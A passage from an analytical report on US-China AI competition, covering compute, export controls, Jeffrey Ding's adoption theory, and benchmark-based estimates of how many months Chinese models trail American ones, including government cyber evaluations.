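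Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A laboratory with equally good researchers but one eleventh of the compute would progress about a third as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are guesses, but talent can probably make up for only part of a compute shortage.

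The shortage would slow research more if AI systems did the work, because the researchers would then run on chips too. In Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with one eleventh of both the research labour and the compute would progress one eleventh as fast. AI systems have already begun to do some of this work. According to Tadepalli, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He puts the share below half because Anthropic had also expanded its research compute. Chips have a large role under either estimate, since AI systems and research compute both depend on them.

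Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers. Still, the redactions suggest that Anthropic has methods its rivals lack.

Some methods also work better for laboratories with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute gets a bit less than half the benefit from the same invention. Few inventions are as important as the transformer, so the disadvantage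 of having less compute is probably smaller for most of them.

However, a good deal of progress is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and published collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, all of which a Chinese laboratory could download. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together these gains come to less than a doubling each year, well below the sixfold estimate of Ho and colleagues. The two studies measured different things at very different scales, but private research could account for much of the gap. How long a compute lead lasts depends heavily on whether American companies can keep that research secret.

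Chips would still matter if Chinese models were as good as American ones. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees", of which the United States could run about ten times as many as China if it had ten times the compute. The same would be true if China stole an American model outright. The value of the extra workers depends on whether companies and governments can find useful work for them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers this more important than inventing the technology first.

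## The case that adoption matters more than invention

Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies like electricity and the computer have so many uses that their gains take decades to arrive, and that most of those gains go to the country that gets the technology into the most workplaces. He opposes what he calls leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating an important new industry early, while it can still keep rivals out. Under that theory, a lead of a few months in AI could be worth a great deal. On a podcast from ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, Ding described the AI contest as a matter of getting advances out of top companies and universities and into small businesses in places like Iowa.

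What economists call general-purpose technologies keep improving for a long time and find uses in nearly every industry, but most of their benefit depends on other things changing around them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) illustrates the resulting delay with factories. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came only after factories replaced the shafts and belts too, and gave each machine its own motor.

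### American machine tools, 1870 to 1914

Machine tools, such as lathes, cut and shape metal. British and French engineers had built the first versions of most general-purpose machine tools by 1850. American engineers then developed lighter, automatic ones that repeated a single operation precisely enough that a part would fit any copy of the product. Arms makers used this method first, and manufacturers of consumer goods adopted it later.

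Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, considers the spread of this method a key reason why the American economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's between 1870 and 1914. Leading-sector theory has trouble explaining Germany's slower growth, because Germany had the star chemists and led the new chemical industry. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen summarise his explanation, which is that the United States gained more from chemistry than Germany did by using basic chemical processes on a large scale in many industries.

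Ding argues that a technology spreads when a country has many ordinary engineers with the skills to fit it to a particular mill or workshop. These engineers need training, which mechanics' institutes provided through night lectures during Britain's industrial revolution and computer science degrees later provided for the computer.

Americans invented the automatic machine tools as well as adopting them, so this is not a clean case of America adopting what others invented. The United States also had a large and growing population, which makes it hard to tell how much machine tools contributed to its rise.

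Ding argues that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1980s and 1990s because computers spread less widely through its economy, even though Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics. David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was simply too small. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%, while China's total is still around 65%. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but not that slow computerisation stopped it.

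Daniel Drezner complains that the theory only works in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. That seems a smaller problem for AI, which people already use for software, medicine and customer service.

### How quickly does China adopt?

Ding (2023) believes China is much better at inventing than at adopting. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, he split the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure invention, such as research spending by a country's top companies, and those that measure adoption, such as links between businesses and universities. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention, close to the American 11.9. For adoption it was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. The American rank also drops, so big countries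 may generally rank lower on his adoption indicators, but China's drops by more than twice as many places.

Ding's main example is cloud computing, which matters because many companies will rent AI over the internet instead of running it on their own machines. In 2018, American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. Ding partly blames the Chinese government. Its censorship and data rules make foreign cloud services hard for small businesses to use, and large state-owned companies hesitate to hand their data to an outside provider.

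China also had a shortage of people to teach the necessary skills. Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29.

Much of this evidence is old. In May 2026 Ding repeated in his newsletter that China's cloud adoption rate was half the American one (ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*), but he gave no date for the figure, and the ratio is close to the one from 2018. A newer survey by the research firm Forrester suggests a mature market, but it is weak evidence that China has closed the gap since 2018. *China cloud market turns to compliance & resilience* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 75% of the Chinese cloud decision-makers surveyed had more than six years' experience of public cloud services, which means they started before the middle of 2020. A survey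 of cloud decision-makers also provides little information about companies that don't use the cloud.

Judgements about Chinese technology can go out of date quickly. In the 2023 testimony, Ding quoted an article he had co-written, which said Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". By April 2026 Chan put the lag at several months or more. The earlier estimate was about invention, so the adoption gap could remain even if that estimate is now wrong. However, the adoption figures are even older.

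### AI Plus and the evidence from 2026

The Chinese government seems to agree with Ding that adoption matters more than invention. According to Chan, its policymakers are less interested in artificial general intelligence than in using AI throughout the economy. Their "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. The latest five-year plan and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund also give priority to robots and other machines that use AI.

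It is harder to say how much of this has happened. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese car makers are trying humanoids on assembly lines. That is a lot of humanoids, but very few machines for an economy the size of China's. Chan notes that many people consider two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, the world leaders in self-driving cars.

The figures most favorable to China are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. But most leading American models cannot be downloaded, so this comparison leaves out the models that American businesses pay for. American AI companies earn far more from their models than Chinese ones do, but revenue understates the use of Chinese models because it leaves out companies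 that run them for free.

Some of those companies are American. Airbnb's customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Chan, and the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from Moonshot AI, according to ChinAI. In these cases an American company benefited from a Chinese invention, much as Ding's theory would suggest. China's lead in downloads therefore partly reflects adoption in other countries.

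The United States probably still uses AI more widely in business than China does, mainly because its companies started with better software and cloud services. There is less evidence about government offices. AI Plus shows that Chinese leaders want officials to use AI, but it doesn't show whether officials do.

### Why armed forces adopt some inventions and not others

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that an armed force can take up a new way of fighting only if it can pay for the equipment and change its recruitment, training and operations to suit. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. He expects an innovation to spread slowly if each unit costs a lot or if using it well requires a major reorganisation.

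Aircraft carriers demand both money and reorganisation. According to a review of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation. The obstacle to adopting suicide bombing was organisational. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

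The aircraft carrier is also a good example of an inventor losing its advantage. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented it in 1918. Britain had the world's best battleship fleet and at first saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for its guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out how to use carriers as floating airfields.

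It is difficult to measure in advance how well an organisation will cope with change. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of how rigid it was, but critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. Anyone comparing the American and Chinese armed forces has the same problem, since both are old and very large.

AI could fall almost anywhere in Horowitz's scheme. Training a frontier model is expensive, but copying the finished software costs almost nothing. Using AI to label drone footage changes little about how an air force works, but replacing piloted aircraft with drone swarms threatens the jobs and status of the pilots who run it, so they are likely to resist. Horowitz expected commercial AI to spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them, unless the most important uses required secret military research or enormous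 computing power.

Ding and Dafoe doubt that commercial technology narrows the gaps so easily. In 1904 Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces depend on the skills, companies and infrastructure of the civilian economy.

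By that reasoning the United States should do well. ChinAI says the American armed forces probably lead the world in getting cloud computing from private companies. Ding also finds that China trails far behind in sharing technology, facilities and people between its military and civilian industries. But an army that wants AI in its drones and vehicles also needs factories to make them. Chan considers manufacturing and electronics Chinese strengths, so under Ding and Dafoe's theory China could have the advantage in drones even if the United States has it in software.

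### Export controls over a longer horizon

Suppose export controls limit China's computing power for six years, after which Chinese companies can make all the chips the country needs. If AI begins to change the balance of power in two years, the controls help the United States for the next four. If it takes ten years, the controls will have stopped limiting China by then, and the United States will have lost its Chinese customers and the ability to threaten to cut off their supply of chips.

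The six years are invented, but Ding's argument about the controls has the same structure. He warns that they may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry and lead companies to rearrange their supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. In ChinAI he argues that if AI takes a decade or longer to have a large effect, these risks matter more relative to the benefits of a short lead, which shrink. He would rather the United States trained more people to use AI, through community colleges for example, and helped small businesses adopt it. He also wants it to keep admitting Chinese students, who add to the supply of American AI engineers.

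This argument holds only if the controls significantly speed up China's independence from American chips. If China would have stopped buying them within ten years anyway, as Chhabra expects, the United States gives up much less by refusing to sell them now.

Adoption also requires chips, so a country with too few would have to ration AI in its hospitals as well as its laboratories. Ding's theory is therefore compatible with controls that slow Chinese adoption. His case against the controls depends on the chip shortage ending before adoption is far along.

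### Could AI install itself?

Anthropic's *2028* paper rejects a long timeline for adoption, saying a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding points out in ChinAI that the evidence for this comes from the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks, and he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. An army fighting for survival is also likely to change faster than one at peace.

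A better argument for speed is that AI faces fewer of the obstacles that slowed electricity. Factories had to replace their equipment to use electricity, and few people knew how to do it. AI software runs on computers and networks that most offices already have. It can also write the code that connects it to a company's systems and explain to the staff how to use it, so it supplies some of the skill that Ding considers the bottleneck. Wei and Solingen asked whether this makes AI a special case that drives its own adoption. Ding did not address this question in his reply to his reviewers.

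Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which the AI worked. Ding infers that a whole economy would need far longer to make such changes. That is probably right, but the experiment also suggests that a small, willing group can reorganise its work quickly. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research also suggests that some organisations can adopt AI quickly, although a company that makes AI is not a typical user.

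Ding also distrusts the forecasts used to justify urgency, having heard since 2017 that artificial general intelligence is two years away. Past mistakes justify caution about the date, but they are a poor reason to plan only for a slow transition, especially now that AI systems do part of AI research. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, thinks that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) would transform American strategy if it arrived within three to five years.

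Even if the first installation takes years, later improvements can spread much faster. Once a factory had a motor on every machine, it could use power from a better generator without being rebuilt. Similarly, a company that has already connected an AI model to its records and trained its staff can often switch to a stronger model in days. A lead of a few months would then matter more in 2030 than in 2026, because more organisations would be ready to use the better model immediately.

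Some uses of AI need hardly any adoption. A small team could use a model that finds software flaws to attack thousands of organisations, even if none of them had adopted AI. For such attacks, a lead of a few months could matter a lot, even if factories and hospitals take twenty years to adopt the technology. Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. But he told the Senate in 2023 that his argument was mainly about economic growth, and that for military power it may be right to focus on who invents first.

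## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the lag in 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and some from people reading percentages as if they measured time. The more careful measurements mostly fall between four and eight months.

### How test scores become months

Testers measure the lag by giving many models the same tasks and scoring them all on one scale of ability. They then find when an American model first scored as high as the best Chinese model.

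Building the scale takes some care, because solving 40% of a hard test can show more ability than solving 60% of an easy one. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, dealt with this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by borrowing a method from school examinations. The method, item response theory, estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that a model solves a task is

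*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

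Under this formula, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

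An easy test can make a large difference in ability look small. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 78% chance, but if DeepSeek's model has a 95% chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 99.6% chance.

CAISI converted the gap in ability into months by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

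In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models reached China's current level, and the forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months, but the trend lines suggested that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, partly because that model was ahead of the American trend when Anthropic announced it. The forward-looking gap matters more for planning, but it is a forecast, and nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

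### Seven months or four?

Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into one index. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average up to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the top American score was no higher than that model's, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

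A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops suddenly. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and seven months had passed since an American model first scored as high. The next day Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. The average lag over all days will therefore be longer than the lag on the day of a Chinese release, when most people take an interest.

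Epoch AI gives a shorter lag for 2026, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because the strongest open models were Chinese.

The four-month figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's other numbers. The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the American frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes about seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

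Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Because scores are uncertain, the researchers redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every score each time. They counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws, so a model that is probably weaker can qualify. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag becomes six months.

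The remaining month is probably due to unusually fast American progress. The top score on the index rose from 150.3 to 161.7 between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 21 points a year, so an 8-point gap corresponded to less time than usual.

Six months seems the better estimate of how far these models trailed. The 5% rule also makes it easier for a model with few published test results to count as having caught up, because its score is more uncertain.

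### What developers choose to report

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found an eight-month lag for the same model. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included two tests whose tasks are not public, so that developers cannot easily train on them.

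Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The scores vary a great deal from test to test:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
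| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software faults (public) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles (public) | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (held out) | 44% | 42% | 78% |

SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and PortBench, which is held out, both test software engineering. The Chinese models trail GPT-5.5 by 6 or 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by about 35 on PortBench. A ceiling effect cannot explain the small gap on SWE-Bench Verified, because a score of 75% leaves plenty of room for a better model to pull ahead. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did clearly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

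The likely explanation is that developers tune their models to widely quoted tests. This doesn't have to involve cheating, since a model trained heavily on fixing faults in well-known Python projects will become good at that task. The hacking puzzles also show a wide gap, although they are public, and neither company had published cybersecurity results. So whether a test is secret may matter less than whether the developer wants to advertise its results.

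An earlier model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, showed the same pattern when CAISI tested it in November 2025. It scored 93% on a mathematics competition, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but 56% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025.

The estimated gap also depends on which Chinese model is measured. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch AI's index. On that index, DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight and a half months behind American models, close to CAISI's estimate, while Kimi K2.6 is only five months behind. Eight months is therefore probably right for DeepSeek's model but too long for China as a whole.

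### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 did more than any other model in 2026 to persuade people that the American lead had shrunk to weeks. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. By then, Claude Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for a week.

scaling01 calculated the lag from two indexes. On the one published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, because its score fell between those of two American models from February and March.

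The two indexes measure somewhat different abilities. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks, where a model carries out a job in many steps, and to fairly short coding problems. Chinese developers work on these abilities more than on most others. Of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, 24 covered agent tasks and vision, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

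scaling01 thinks of the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. A company choosing a model to write web pages might find no American lead at all. The longer lag is the better guide to whether Chinese developers can do whatever American ones can.

scaling01 had only a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI later settled on 157.3, which still falls between the same two American models. The uncertainty is large, though. The low end of the range for Kimi K3's score corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the high end to a little under three.

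In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakens its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but government testers soon found evidence consistent with this suspicion.

### Cybersecurity

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills within a week of its announcement. In the first test, ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target machine. The best American models achieved this for 20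 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

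The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall cybersecurity score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench. Still, a model only weeks behind in every area should have done much better. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven skills.

Britain's AISI had already published a longer comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between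 January and September 2025.

AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its results slightly understate the open models' abilities, since it did not look for the best way to run them. The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, so a four-month lag behind February's models does not mean that Chinese developers will match April's models in August.

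The lag could be shorter in practice because the Chinese models cost less to run. AISI gave every model the same allowance of text to read and write. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with the older Claude models.

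But the leader's progress was speeding up, so each month of lag meant a larger difference in ability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the midpoints of AISI's ranges for the lag, the leader could handle tasks twice as long as the follower could in 2025, and 2^(5.5/4.7), or about 2.2, times as long in 2026. The ranges are wide, but these figures suggest that the lag shortened without narrowing the gap in ability.

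### Why a 3% gap can be several months

The smallest estimates of the American lead are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence reported an average gap of 10% to 15% over the year to May 2026, then 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was about 3% by October.

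Stanford's figure is the percentage gap between two models' ratings. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a rating of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, is rated about 40 points lower. The percentage means very little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10,000 to both ratings would shrink the gap to well under 1% without changing anything about the models.

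The 40-point gap is more informative. If the ratings follow the chess convention, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. This small margin is evidence that Chinese models answer ordinary questions nearly as well as American ones, but they could still be much worse at hard questions.

Epoch AI's index shows that percentage gaps between models' scores can be misleading. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it scored 3.2% below Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring American model. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 22% below Fable 5. Since that 22% gap represents more than three years of very fast progress, a 3.2% gap can easily represent several months.

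Bloomberg Intelligence's series is more useful as a trend, if it compared the models the same way each time. The fall from 9% to 6% followed the release of GLM-5.2, which reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, so at least some of that fall may reflect progress specific to popular tests.

### Unreleased models and the testers' interests

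All of these measurements count from the day a company releases or announces a model. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Most other people had to wait until June for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Counting from the day a developer first has a working model would add weeks or months to the American lead.

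Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so unreleased models widen the gap only if American companies hold theirs back longer. scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing before a release, which could add about a month to the gap. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too short because American companies don't always release their best models.

Testers may be biased toward results that suit their country. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Which result the department would prefer is not obvious, since a long lag suggests that the controls work and a short one is a reason to tighten them. Chinese companies have a clearer interest in reporting a short lag, and China Daily is state-owned.

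The estimated gap varies more with the type of test than with the tester's nationality. Stanford and Bloomberg, both American, report the smallest gaps. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by eight months agrees with Epoch AI's index, and the British institute, using its own tasks, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. CAISI also took steps to be fair. It reproduced some of the developers' published results and used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10%.

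Chinese experts disagree with each other too. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Two to three years is well above the 14-month maximum that Epoch AI found, so Zhang probably overstates how much has changed. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, which is close to what CAISI found.

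### Is the lag shrinking?

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 allow a consistent comparison over time. The table includes every Chinese model that set a new Chinese record on the index between January 2025 and mid-August 2026. The lag is the time since the first American model that scored at least as high.

| Released | Chinese model | First American model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
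| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 1.1 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | o1 | 5.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | o3 | 3.3 |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | o3 | 5.5 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | o3 | 6.7 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 7.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
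| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The average lag is 4.9 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was unusually close to American models, which helps to explain the alarm it caused, but Chinese developers didn't stay that close. The lag grew through 2025 and then shrank a little from April 2026. Because there are so few models and their scores are so uncertain, the data look like a steady lag of roughly five or six months with a lot of noise.

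People have read trends in both directions into single releases. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind American models as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. Two months later, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind.

The difference in scores shrank quickly in the summer of 2026, from almost 11 points in late April to about 5 when Kimi K3 appeared. Chinese models gained 6 points in that time, while the best American score rose by less than 1. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. If so, some of the apparent catch-up came from a pause in American releases.

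The evidence from the autumn is thinner. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that matches Epoch AI's figure from the spring. Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure of a 3% gap reflects the period soon after a Chinese advance, because DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in September.

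In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of "up to nine months", pointing to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is the upper end of what might happen, not evidence that the lag has already grown. The method in the table would also give nine months for early December if no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 since July, but Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure suggests that at least one has.

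As of the start of December 2026, the lag appears to have been fairly steady since mid-2025 and may have narrowed slightly in 2026. Chinese models have come much closer to American ones on coding and everyday tasks than on difficult hacking or unfamiliar software problems. There is no good evidence that the overall lag is about to disappear, and confirming a real widening would take several more releases.

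A steady lag is also weak evidence about what Chinese developers could do alone, because American models kept improving throughout. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate abilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. A Chinese laboratory that is six months behind could be relying on either kind, and its test scores would look the same.

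## How AI capabilities spread without chips

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a developer with less computing power than its rivals can stay close to them. It can improve its methods and data faster than they do, replicate their inventions, or use their models, for example by training on the outputs. Only the first could put it in the lead, because the other two depend on work its rivals have already done.

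### How other developers caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in a May 2020 paper that gave the model's size and design and listed the sources of its training text. OpenAI did not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a series by Ben Cottier for the research group Rethink Priorities, traces what other developers did next.

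DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was the first rival to outperform GPT-3. It finished training its Gopher model in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Outside researchers did not get access to a comparable model until May 2022, almost two years after the paper, when Meta shared OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of engineers who could keep a training run going on hundreds of chips. In April 2021, Huawei announced a model slightly larger than GPT-3 but trained on much less text.

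Few of these developers were trying to reproduce GPT-3 exactly. Most were already building language models and took the next step on their own, though OpenAI's success gave them a reason to spend more. Cottier also describes a "cascade", in which training software, datasets and smaller models spread freely and make a large model easier to build, even if its owner never releases it.

American developers now keep the size and training methods of their best models secret, so followers can't start from the leader's paper. Yet the wait for a downloadable equivalent has fallen from about two years to about six months. More companies have large data centres and experienced engineers. Followers can also send millions of queries to the leader's model, whereas OpenAI let relatively few people use GPT-3 in its first year.

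### Papers, downloads, people and stolen files

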